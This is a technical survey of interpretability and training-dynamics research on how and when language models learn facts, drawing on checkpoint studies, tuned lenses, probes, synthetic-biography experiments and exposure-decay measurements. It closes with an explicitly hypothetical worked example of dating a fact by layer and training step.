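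Tests of this kind take little enough compute to repeat many times. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) split the training text into 42 slices, saved the model after each one, and compared its answers with the number of times each fact had appeared in training so far. Testing all 42 saved models took about a day on a single GPU.

### One fact in six formats

The point in training at which a model seems to learn a fact, judging by its outputs, also depends on the format of the question. Elhelo and colleagues found this when they followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The facts covered five relations, including capitals, official languages and the instruments musicians play. A hundred of the checkpoints came from the main stage of pretraining, about 14,000 steps apart, and the other five came from later stages.

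Their expectation that a fact should carry over between formats assumes that the model keeps it in one place. To state it exactly, write E(f, t) for the first checkpoint at which fact f passes the test in format t, E(f, other) for the first at which it passes in any other format, and E(t) for the first at which at least 25% of all facts pass in format t. The prediction is then

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other), E(t) ).

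Suppose the model first reliably completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" at step 70,000 and masters multiple choice at step 99,000. It should then pick "Paris" from a list by step 99,000. If it first does so at step 140,000, the fact has appeared 41,000 steps late.

Of the 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 349 were excluded because they could not be used to test the prediction. In 174 of these, the fact had first appeared in that format. In the other 175, the model had lost either the format or the fact by the expected step. Of the remaining 1,031 cases, 47.9% missed the deadline.

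| Format | Step at which 25% of facts pass | Facts that appeared on time |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choose the *wrong* answer | 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | after the main stage | 65.3% |

When true-or-false questions are excluded as the second format, facts that the model first showed by producing the answer appeared on time in another format in 40–90% of cases, compared with 3–42% for facts it first showed by choosing between answers. Picking "Paris" out of four cities takes less knowledge than naming it, so a multiple-choice test can date a fact to well before the model could state it.

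The deadline, E(f, other), is somewhat unfair because it is the earliest of five dates, each set by when a probability crosses a threshold. If one format crosses early by luck, the deadline comes too soon for the sixth format. A delay of a single checkpoint also counts as a failure. Excluding facts that the model had lost again removes some of this error. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the 7-billion-parameter model, with failure rates of 50.9% and 49.2%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 50.3% at the usual threshold but only 33.5% at the strictest, so the exact failure rate is uncertain.

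In a separate analysis that doesn't rely on deadlines, Elhelo and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the answers' log probabilities they could explain by some facts and some formats being easier than others. The rest, apart from differences between wordings, was specific to the combination of fact and format. This part grew from 4% of the variation early in pretraining to 23% in the finished model, so further training does not seem to make the formats converge.

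OLMo-3 learned to answer true-or-false questions last, but the order can reverse. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned existing models on invented facts and found that the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. Those models had presumably learned to judge statements long before fine-tuning, whereas OLMo-3 had to learn the true-or-false format as well as the facts.

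### Separate parameters for separate formats

To find out why a fact might be available in one format and missing in another, Elhelo and colleagues searched for the parts of a model that support each pairing of fact and format. For each pairing, they trained a mask that selects attention heads and MLP neurons. Switching off the selected parts should remove the answer, and copying their activations into a run where a placeholder such as "xx" replaces the subject should restore it. Neither step should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format, and the mask should select as few parts as possible.

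The search found such masks in all four models tested. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the format, and by no more than 8% elsewhere. Copying the activations recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. These figures come from question wordings that the search had not used.

However, the search can't show that the formats share nothing. Its objective penalises removing any part that another format needs, so the search tends to leave out shared parts even if the model relies on them heavily. The restored answers also depend on the rest of the network, which may do much of the computation. The masks are good evidence that part of the storage is specific to a format, which is close to what Elhelo and colleagues claim.

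The separation also depends partly on how much the model writes before it answers. With the selected parts removed, Gemma-2-9B lost 20–72% of its accuracy on questions about the country of a landmark when it had to answer at once, but 12–30% when it could reason in writing first. Removing the parts for other formats affected it more when it reasoned. The training step at which a model appears to learn a fact may therefore be later when measured with direct answers than with written reasoning, though the experiments covered only finished models.

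The masks also come from finished models, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2, not from the OLMo-3 checkpoints. They suggest why a model might learn facts at different times in different formats, but they don't track a fact as the model learns it.

### Which facts come first

Averaging over many facts shows the order of learning more clearly than following single facts does. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 facts on the finished version of an earlier model, OLMo-7B, and on 40 of its checkpoints up to step 200,000. For facts whose answers are mostly places, such as capitals and company headquarters, the model ranked the correct first token highest in 80% of cases by step 25,000. For facts whose answers are people, such as authors and chief executives, this took until step 70,000.

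The right name was often among the model's top ten tokens before it ranked first. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains many more well-known people than well-known places, so the model has more candidates to tell apart when the answer is a person. Guessing could also make the model appear to learn facts about places earlier than it does, since a model that has learned only that Canadian subjects go with Canadian cities could guess "Ottawa" in a few attempts.

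This difference between relations matters for interpreting the correlation between layers and training steps. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps also decoded answers worst when they were people's names. A tuned lens could therefore decode such answers only at later layers simply because an affine map fits them badly. These facts would then appear late in both the layers and training, even if the model retrieved them no deeper in the network than it retrieves capitals.

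When a model appears to learn something can depend as much on the rule used to date the learning as on what is learned. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks, including naming a country's capital, through the training of models from four families. When they dated each task by the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy, the order of the tasks was much the same in every model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The consistency disappeared when they instead used a fraction of each model's own best score. A model that never does a task well can reach this relative threshold early, because it needs only a few correct answers. The dates also apply to whole tasks, so a model can pass the capitals task without knowing the capital of France.

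Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tried to sort questions by how steadily the underlying knowledge appears on the web. They used eight models of the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. For each question and its correct answer, they measured the negative log-likelihood per token, which is low when a model finds the text predictable, and calculated

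temporal variability = standard deviation across the eight models / mean across the eight models.

If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the score is 0.05. A high score means that the text's predictability depends on the year of the training data, but the answer itself may not change over time. For example, one high-scoring question is when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite.

They then followed 16,239 questions from six benchmarks through the training of six other models. Early in training, the models answered high-scoring and low-scoring questions about equally well. By the end, accuracy was higher on the high-scoring questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

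The results don't establish that models learn steadily documented knowledge first. The low-scoring questions were not ahead at the start, and the later difference in learning speed was not statistically significant once Su and colleagues averaged the results within each of the four model families. Part of the gap reflects difficulty. After they adjusted for how predictable the text was on average, the gap stayed at 6.9 points on the two science sets and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but fell to 0.5 on three tests of common sense. With further adjustments for how well the yearly models answered, the overall gap was 1.4 points. The benchmarks also mix recall with reasoning, so the study is better evidence about kinds of questions than about facts in the sense of subject, relation and object.

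### Applying a lens to an earlier checkpoint

Outputs show only when the model can give an answer. To see at which layer the answer was readable at step 50,000, a researcher has to apply a lens to that checkpoint. If h(l, s) is the vector after layer l at training step s, a tuned lens gives

softmax( U · Norm( A(l) · h(l, s) + b(l) ) ).

Training changes every part of this expression, including the unembedding U, so the direction that raises the score of "Paris" at the end of training may have a different effect at step 50,000. The researcher therefore has to choose which checkpoint to take each part from.

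| Lens | Unembedding from | Translator from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | final checkpoint | final checkpoint | both may be wrong for step s |
| Transferred | step s | final checkpoint | layer l may have used a different basis at step s |
| Refitted | step s | step s | the lens changes along with the model |
| Logit lens | step s | none | layer l may match the output's basis better at some steps than at others |

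The invented two-dimensional model shows how a transferred lens can fail. In the finished model, layer 5 rotates its vectors by 90 degrees, and the translator rotates them back. Suppose that at step 50,000 the unembedding already has its final form and the model already answers "Paris", but layer 5 does not yet rotate its vectors. The vector for France is then (3, 0). The final checkpoint's translator sends it to (0, −3), which scores 3 for "the", 0 for "Paris" and −3 for "London". The researcher would conclude that "Paris" was not yet readable at layer 5, although the plain logit lens would have found it.

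The main evidence that translators trained on one version of a model can work on another comes from fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They kept the lens's translators but used Vicuna's unembedding. For comparison, they trained a second lens on Vicuna. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses. On general web text, the transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the second lens did.

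That worst case isn't negligible. English tokens are typically about four bytes long, so 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token. This figure is also an average over all kinds of text, and the lens could do better or worse on prompts about capitals. More importantly, fine-tuning changes a finished model relatively little, while pretraining builds the representations from random weights. Translators probably transfer well between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, but the result for Vicuna doesn't show whether they still work on a checkpoint from the first tenth of the run.

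### Refitting the lens

Training new translators at every checkpoint solves the basis problem, but each tuned lens then learns to match the output of its own checkpoint, so its target changes whenever the model's answers change.

Suppose that at step 20,000 the vector at "is" after layer 2 is (1, 1) for France and (1, −1) for the UK, and that the model still answers "the" to both prompts. A lens fitted at this checkpoint learns to output "the". By step 40,000, the later layers have learned to look up capitals, and the model answers "Paris" and "London". A lens fitted at this checkpoint learns to map each country's vector to its capital, so it outputs "Paris" for France at layer 2. The onset layer appears to have dropped to 2, but the layer 2 vectors are the same at both checkpoints, and only the later layers and the lens have changed.

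Swapping the lenses would show this. If the lens from step 40,000 also decodes "Paris" from the step 20,000 activations, the change was not in layer 2. A failure to decode it is harder to interpret, since the basis may simply have moved between the two checkpoints. Lenses from several checkpoints in between would help, because the basis should move less over each interval.

A refitted Jacobian lens can also change while the layer it reads stays the same, because it depends on all the later layers. A probe's target is steadier, since the correct label for France is "Paris" at every step, whatever the model answers. The researcher still has to retrain the probe as the basis changes and repeat the controls for memorised labels each time, because early and late checkpoints may differ in how easily a probe can tell countries apart.

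Refitting also adds random error. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that two equally good lenses for the same checkpoint can give different top tokens. If the onset layer of a fact moves from 20 to 18 between two checkpoints, the researcher needs to know how far it moves between two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint. Fitting every lens with the same settings removes one source of difference. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) did this when it compared tuned lenses across many models, so that differences between the lenses would reflect the models.

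In that study, training a set of lenses took a few hours for models with one billion parameters and about four days for models with 32 billion. At the larger size, refitting the lenses for 143 checkpoints one after another would take more than a year and a half on the same hardware. A researcher could reduce this time by first using the model's outputs to estimate when it learned the fact, then fitting lenses only for the checkpoints around that point.

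### Looking inside successive checkpoints

Few studies have applied a lens throughout training. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) used the logit lens on successive checkpoints of three models, two of them versions of OLMo, and counted how often each layer's top token was the right answer to a benchmark question. It also trained probes on the layers. The aim was to choose layers to compare with brain activity. The results are accuracies over whole benchmarks, so they do not give an onset layer for any one fact.

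Hakimi and colleagues looked at components instead of layers. At each checkpoint of OLMo-7B, they traced the prediction backwards from the output and kept the attention heads and MLPs whose contributions exceeded a threshold. This method doesn't use a trained map, which could itself change between checkpoints. The number of heads involved grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed to many kinds of tokens appeared early and mostly stayed, while heads that contributed only to the answers of particular facts kept changing.

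Some heads had such an answer-specific role in the finished model or at the last checkpoint before it, but only about 20% of them had the role in both. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign of frequent turnover. But the last of their 40 checkpoints comes from step 200,000, and training ended after step 650,000, so the change may have been gradual. A fixed threshold also exaggerates turnover, because a head whose contribution hovers around it will seem to gain and lose its role. Even so, the result suggests that a model can keep answering "Paris" while the heads that contribute to the answer change. If the new heads are in other layers, the onset layer could move long after the acquisition step.

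Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint are hard to use for following a fact through such changes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a small number of learned features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that these features are specific to the activations the autoencoder was trained on. Two autoencoders from different checkpoints therefore have separate lists of features, with nothing to match a feature in one list to a feature in the other.

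That study uses crosscoders, which learn a single list of features for several checkpoints. Each feature has its own vector for each checkpoint, and the relative lengths of these vectors show which checkpoints have the feature. For two checkpoints, this relative length runs from 0 (only in the first) to 1 (only in the second), with shared features in between. The study also estimates how much each feature contributes to the correct answer, which a lens reading does not show.

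Work that uses crosscoders to compare checkpoints has so far covered linguistic abilities, not facts. A crosscoder fitted to the checkpoints before and after a model learns a fact could in principle show whether a new feature appears or the model starts to use an old one differently. That would work only if the crosscoder devoted a feature to something as narrow as the capital of France, but a feature for France or for capital cities in general seems more likely.

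## Training experiments with facts whose exposure is known

Measuring how long a model takes to learn a fact requires knowing when the fact first appeared in its training. Researchers can rarely determine this from checkpoints of ordinary models, even when the training text is public. Gottesman and colleagues could list every training step whose text mentioned both France and Paris, but a text can convey a fact in words that a search would miss. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the example of Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. Deleting every copy of the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" from the training text could still leave a question about where he grew up, a French version or an ungrammatical one.

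If researchers invent a person and write every training sentence about her, they know the wording and training step of each exposure, and the facts cannot appear elsewhere in the training data.

### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six attributes each. The table shows one of these people and two of the wordings for each attribute.

| Attribute | Value for Anya Briar Forger | One wording | Another wording |
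|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | October 2, 1996 | was born on | came into this world on |
| Birth city | Princeton, NJ | spent her early years in | originated from |
| University | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at | pursued advanced coursework at |
| Major | Communications | completed her education with a focus on | dedicated her studies to |
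| Employer | Meta Platforms | had a professional role at | developed her career at |
| Work city | Menlo Park, CA | was employed in | gained work experience in |

A program writes each sentence by picking one of about 50 templates and filling in the value. It draws the values at random, except for the work city, which is determined by the employer. The employer therefore cannot be guessed from the name.

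### A plateau before the first facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the dataset to follow learning step by step. They trained a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters on 64,000 invented people, for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies. Each person appeared about 32 times, or once every 500 steps on average. Every sentence repeated the full name, and the order of the sentences changed each time. For each person, they reserved 5 of the 25 templates per attribute for testing, so the model could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had seen.

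Their main measure was the model's loss on the attribute values. They compared it with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of an ideal model that predicts from the overall frequency of each value and has no information about any particular person. A loss below this baseline requires some information about individuals. With 100 equally common majors, for example, the baseline for the major is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

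The loss first dropped quickly to the baseline, as the model learned which values exist. It plateaued there, then fell further as the model began to connect people with their attributes. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the dataset. Zucchet and colleagues take this to support a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. With more people, those biographies are further apart. They also mention that the parameters could be stuck near a saddle point, a region where the loss is almost flat.

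Performance barely changes during the plateau, but the model increasingly attends to the person's name when it predicts the first token of an attribute. Earlier in training, it attends mostly to the words that identify the type of attribute, which is enough to learn that "worked at" precedes a company.

To test whether attention causes the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved it at several steps. They then trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns on every text with those of a saved version of the reference model. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model.

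Their explanation is that training cannot easily correct how the model processes a name if the position that predicts the employer does not attend to that name. The patching experiment is good evidence that attention is a bottleneck, but weaker evidence for the circuit they propose, because they identified that circuit from correlations between attention and learning. The reference model had also trained on the same people, so its later attention patterns might carry information about them.

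### Frequent people shorten the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues next made some people more common than others, so that the probability of drawing the i-th person was proportional to

i^(−α).

With α = 0, everyone appears equally often. With α = 0.7 and 64,000 people, the first person appears about 2,300 times as often as the last. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, probably because the model can develop the right attention patterns on a few frequent people and then use them for everyone else. But the model sees the rarest people less often and learns them more slowly.

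Training on a small group first and then on the whole population reduces this disadvantage. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained only on 83,000 people recalled 97.7% of those people's attributes, or 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000.

These results make it harder to explain why a model learned a fact when it did. Two people could appear equally often and at the same intervals, yet the model might learn about one much sooner because other people in the dataset had already shortened the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues also suggest that the final model retains nothing from the data it saw before the plateau ended. If so, knowing when a fact first appeared may be of little use in estimating when the model learned it.

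As soon as the model began to learn about the people in the dataset, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who never appeared in training, though it was less confident about them on average. If a lens shows a company with high probability at some layer, this is therefore evidence that the model knows where a person works only if the company is the right one.

### Biographies a model can recite but not use

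A model can also memorise a fact yet be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on one biography per person, with the attributes always in the same order. After 540 passes over the data, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

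It answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and most of these correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Training a model with 682 million parameters for 1,350 passes did not solve the problem, nor did trying many fine-tuning settings. Varying the biographies solved it, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the accuracy of a probe that predicts the first token of the employer's name before the text has stated any of the six attributes.

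| Biographies per person | Correct answers, all attributes | Employer probe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.7% | about 2% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% | 5.5% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The probe comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's P-probing, where P stands for position. They gave the model a biography and trained linear classifiers on its last hidden layer at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. In the model trained on one biography per person, the employer probe's accuracy stayed near 2% until the position just before the employer, then jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings per person, the probe succeeded from the first position, so the name was enough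 to predict the employer.

Their other design, Q-probing (for query), gives the model only the person's full name, between a start token and an end token. A linear classifier then reads the last hidden layer at the end token. The probe's accuracy closely tracked accuracy on the questions. Both designs also allow a small trainable change to the embeddings, so the probes are not strictly linear. But that extra capacity cannot explain the gap between the models, because the same kind of probe failed on one and succeeded on the other.

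Training on varied biographies of some people also helped models answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, to a training set of people with only one biography each. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities alone, accuracy on the others rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half. Training text that never mentions a fact can therefore help a model answer questions about it.

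### Reading the subject's last token

If a lens shows no sign of "Meta" at "Forger" in any layer, the model may not have learned where Anya works, or it may need the rest of her biography to produce the answer. In the model with one biography per person, a lens at the last word before the employer would show "Meta" by the final layer, since the model predicts it correctly there. A lens at the name would probably show nothing, so the same fact in the same checkpoint would have an onset layer at only one of the two positions.

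Even if the model connects the employer with the name, the logit lens and the tuned lens may miss the connection, because they target the next token, which after "Anya Briar Forger" is a word like "was". Geva and colleagues likewise found that the answer usually ranked low at the subject's last token. A probe or a Jacobian lens may do better at that position.

A correct reading at the name is more informative because it suggests that the model can retrieve the fact without the surrounding text, provided the lens does not show the same company after other names. But Allen-Zhu and Li's probes read only the last hidden layer, so they show the position at which a fact becomes available, not the layer.

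Training could also change the position where a probe can detect a fact. If a model is trained on Anya's biography in one wording at first and in several wordings later, it might reproduce her employer in the biography long before a probe can detect the employer at the position of her name. Testing the model by having it continue the biography would then give a much earlier acquisition step than testing it with a direct question.

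### Gain and decay after each exposure

These experiments used small models trained on little except biographies. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested what a single exposure does during ordinary pretraining. They resumed training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They added 120 invented passages to the original training data, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars.

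The model saw 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical form, and another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 steps between repetitions. At each step, the researchers measured the log probability of a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, others reworded it, and others required the model to combine several of the passage's statements.

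The log probability rose soon after each exposure and then declined until the next one. The rise took several steps because the optimizer spreads the effect of each batch over later updates. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the peak within 50 steps of an exposure. They define retainability as the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = [ ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before) ] / [ ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before) ],

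where ℓ is the log probability of the phrase and "before" means before the first exposure. Retainability fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁).

(The published values fit base-10 logarithms.) For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26. Suppose a is 0.25 and ten exposures raise a phrase's log probability from −10 to −6 nats. If 75% of the gain is left after 10 steps, 50% is left after 100 and 25% after 1,000, when the log probability is −9. Even at its peak, the phrase has a probability of only 0.25%. Although each exposure changed the model, a test that requires the right answer to rank first might never detect the gain.

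Chang and colleagues conclude that models learn facts by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades. The gain per exposure was larger in the bigger model but no larger at later pretraining checkpoints. On this view, a model learns popular facts early because it sees them often. Chang and colleagues did not examine the models' generated answers, so their results do not establish how many exposures it takes to reach an acquisition step.

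If the gain from one exposure disappears before the next, the fact may never become probable enough for the model to produce it. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning the learnability threshold. For paraphrased passages and reworded test sentences at the middle checkpoint, their fitted decay line reaches zero after about 87 billion tokens, or 21,000 steps. They followed the decay for only about 1,500 steps, so the estimate extends the line more than tenfold beyond the data. They caution that the real threshold may differ and probably varies between facts.

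The same estimate fell to about 2.5 billion tokens with batches one-sixteenth the size, but measured in steps it fell only from about 21,000 to 9,400. Much of the apparent effect of batch size in this case comes from each step having fewer tokens.

Forgetting can be much faster when the training data change more abruptly. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on facts about new people, and its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network with no attention layers showed similar forgetting, which suggests that the new facts mainly disrupted associations stored in the MLPs.

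### Paraphrases and explanations

Paraphrases made a very large difference to how well models answered Allen-Zhu and Li's questions. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, identical copies gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, and the two conditions were at a similar level by the end of the measurement.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute the disagreement to batch size. They continued training OLMo-2 models on documents published after the models' training data ended. With small batches, models with at least 7 billion parameters overfitted when trained only on the original text. On questions that required inference, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse, but with nine paraphrases it kept improving until about 40. Larger batches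 contain more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting, and at a batch size of 256 the advantage of paraphrases had almost disappeared. The explanation is plausible because Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences and Chang and colleagues used 2,048. But the two studies also differ in the number of exposures and the type of test, and either could matter more.

Lee and colleagues mainly studied what they call auxiliary views, which explain a document's content in another form. They had a language model rewrite 36 papers, court opinions and medical case reports as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. In the experiment closest to ordinary pretraining, they resumed training a 7-billion-parameter model with its original optimizer state and data, and added the new material at each of 100 steps. Every version of the material had the same number of tokens.

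| Added text | Log probability of factual phrases | Multiple choice, facts | Multiple choice, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

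Training on auxiliary views alone gave the best multiple-choice results but the smallest gain in the probability of the exact phrases. The test therefore affects which training text seems to teach facts fastest, much as Elhelo and colleagues found that the question format affects the acquisition step. Leaked answers probably don't explain the multiple-choice gains, because the auxiliary views contained the target phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases. The benefit was small or absent in a 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters.

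Lee and colleagues also improved learning by adding either textbooks on the background that a document assumes or the works it cites. But when they kept the total token count fixed, neither was consistently better than adding more paraphrases. The cited works helped most with factual recall, possibly because they contained the target phrases about twice as often as the textbooks did.

Training on the paraphrases plus the auxiliary views changed the MLPs more in the middle and final layers, and less in layers 16 to 24, than training on the originals did. As in the editing experiments, the layers that changed need not be the layers where the facts became readable.

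### From invented people to ordinary pretraining

Of these results, the gain and decay after exposure probably generalize best, because Chang and colleagues measured them on models with billions of parameters in the middle of ordinary pretraining. But their schedule was unusual, since few obscure facts appear ten times, 100 steps apart. Real facts also usually appear with related ones, which might slow forgetting.

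Zucchet and colleagues found the same phases in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network, so the pattern does not depend on one architecture. But every person in their data has the same six attributes, and the model needs much the same attention patterns for every fact. An ordinary model learns thousands of relations from mixed text, so there is less reason to expect a single, visible plateau. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that each task may have its own plateau, which an average over all facts would hide. Relations appear at different times in public checkpoints, which fits this idea, but differences in how often they occur and how easily they can be guessed could also explain the timing.

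Chang and colleagues saw gains from each exposure even at their earliest checkpoints. The larger OLMo model may already have had the attention patterns it needed for recall by 170 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model learned much less steadily at that stage. The researchers did not test earlier checkpoints, where a plateau would be most likely.

Random attributes also make the start of learning look sharper than it would be for real facts. A model can partly guess a real person's attributes from their name, so there is no simple baseline for how well it would do without having learned them.

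Failures as severe as the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's model are probably uncommon for well-known facts, which appear in many wordings and orders. Rare facts are more at risk, although the celebrity experiment suggests that varied text about other subjects can help. Adding celebrities also helped when a Llama model wrote the biographies in freer prose, raising accuracy on the other people from 10.0% to 76.3%. But the varied text seems to need to be of a similar kind, because when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with general text from Wikipedia and books, the model still struggled to answer questions about the people with one biography. A fact that appears in only one place, in an unusual format, is therefore the most likely to be stored in a form that neither a question nor a lens applied at the subject can retrieve.

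## Dating one fact with a lens, a probe and an intervention

Researchers studying an ordinary model cannot choose when a fact appears in its training data, but they can apply several methods to the same checkpoints and compare the resulting dates. The example below does this for the capital of France, using invented results from an invented model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

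Testing the model's output takes little compute, so the researcher does that at every saved checkpoint before fitting any lens. If "Paris" starts to appear around step 60,000, the researcher picks the checkpoints at 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 steps, plus the final one at 200,000. Any acquisition step is therefore accurate only to the gap between two checkpoints. Elhelo and colleagues note the same limit on their own dates, although they mainly needed the order in which facts appeared.

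### Prompts and controls

The researcher writes ten wordings that stop just before the answer, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital city of France is". The possible answers are 40 capitals, including Paris, that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token. Whether a word is a single token depends on the tokenizer, so *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a patching study of vision-language models, checks separately for each model which of its examples allow single-token patching.

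Each wording also has a version without the subject, "The capital of the country is". Finally, the researcher invents 100 countries and assigns each one a random capital from the list, such as Oslo for Freedonia. The training data contains none of these pairs, so if a method finds Oslo for Freedonia, the result is a false positive. Testing only one invented country would usually miss a false positive rate of 5%.

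### A threshold fixed in advance

For the output, the researcher can use Elhelo and colleagues' threshold of 0.6 for the mean probability and repeat the test at 0.4 and 0.8.

The same threshold would not compare the lenses fairly, because some are more confident than others. Adding 2 to the score of "Paris" raises a probability of 1% to about 7%, but one of 30% to about 76%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends differences between scores for this reason. For the lenses here, naming France must raise the score of "Paris" more than that of any other capital on the list, compared with the prompt that has no subject. This must hold in at least eight of the ten wordings, at both the layer in question and the next one.

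Requiring a second consecutive layer limits false positives. If a reading contained no information, "Paris" would still come first among 40 capitals one time in 40. Across 32 independent layers, it would come first at least once about 55% of the time, but in two consecutive layers only about 2% of the time. Neighbouring layers in a real model are similar, so the true rate is probably higher, which the researcher measures with the 100 invented countries. If more than five of them pass, the researcher tightens the rule before looking at France.

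A rule based on ranks hides gradual change, so it is also worth plotting the score differences layer by layer.

### Running the three kinds of test

The researcher fits a new tuned lens and a new Jacobian lens at each checkpoint, using the same settings. For the Jacobian lens, those settings include the layer at which the derivative ends. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues end the derivative one layer before the last by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. The researcher applies both lenses to layers 1 to 31 at the last token of the prompt.

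The probe classifies whole statements as true or false. The researcher trains it on 2,000 statements about other countries and other relations, none of which mentions France or Paris, then adds each of the 40 capitals to the end of each prompt and applies the same rule to the probe's scores. The probe therefore reads the model after the answer, one position later than the lenses do.

For patching, the researcher copies vectors from the France prompt into the Italy prompt. "How to use and interpret activation patching" advises starting with the residual stream, then moving to smaller components. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers before groups of layers. When they restored three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs together in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects, so patching a group can make a weak peak look strong.

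Their results also show why the researcher should choose the measure in advance. With swapped subjects, the effect on probability was 4.3 times as large for MLPs at the subject's last token as for those at its middle tokens, but the effect on the logit difference was only 1.2 times as large.

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* doesn't patch positions before the first token that differs between the two runs, because the activations there are identical. If "France" is the token changed in "The capital of France is", only "France" and "is" need patching.

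A patch passes if the model then ranks "Paris" first among the 40 capitals in at least eight wordings, again at two neighbouring layers. The recovered effect alone is not enough, because a patch can raise it without supplying any information about France. If each run favours its own capital by the same margin, a patch that only damages the model, leaving "Paris" and "Rome" with equal scores, has a recovered effect of 0.5. "How to use and interpret activation patching" warns about this kind of false positive and suggests checking each answer's score separately.

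### Results by layer and training step

The table gives the onset layer at each checkpoint. A dash means no layer passed. The patching results are for the vector at "is".

| Method | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Acquisition step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (mean probability of "Paris") | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 80,000 |
| Logit lens | – | – | 31 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 60,000 |
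| Tuned lens | – | – | 30 | 25 | 18 | 12 | 60,000 |
| Jacobian lens | – | – | 31 | 27 | 20 | 17 | 60,000 |
| Truth probe, after the answer | – | 20 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 40,000 |
| Patching | – | – | 27 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 60,000 |

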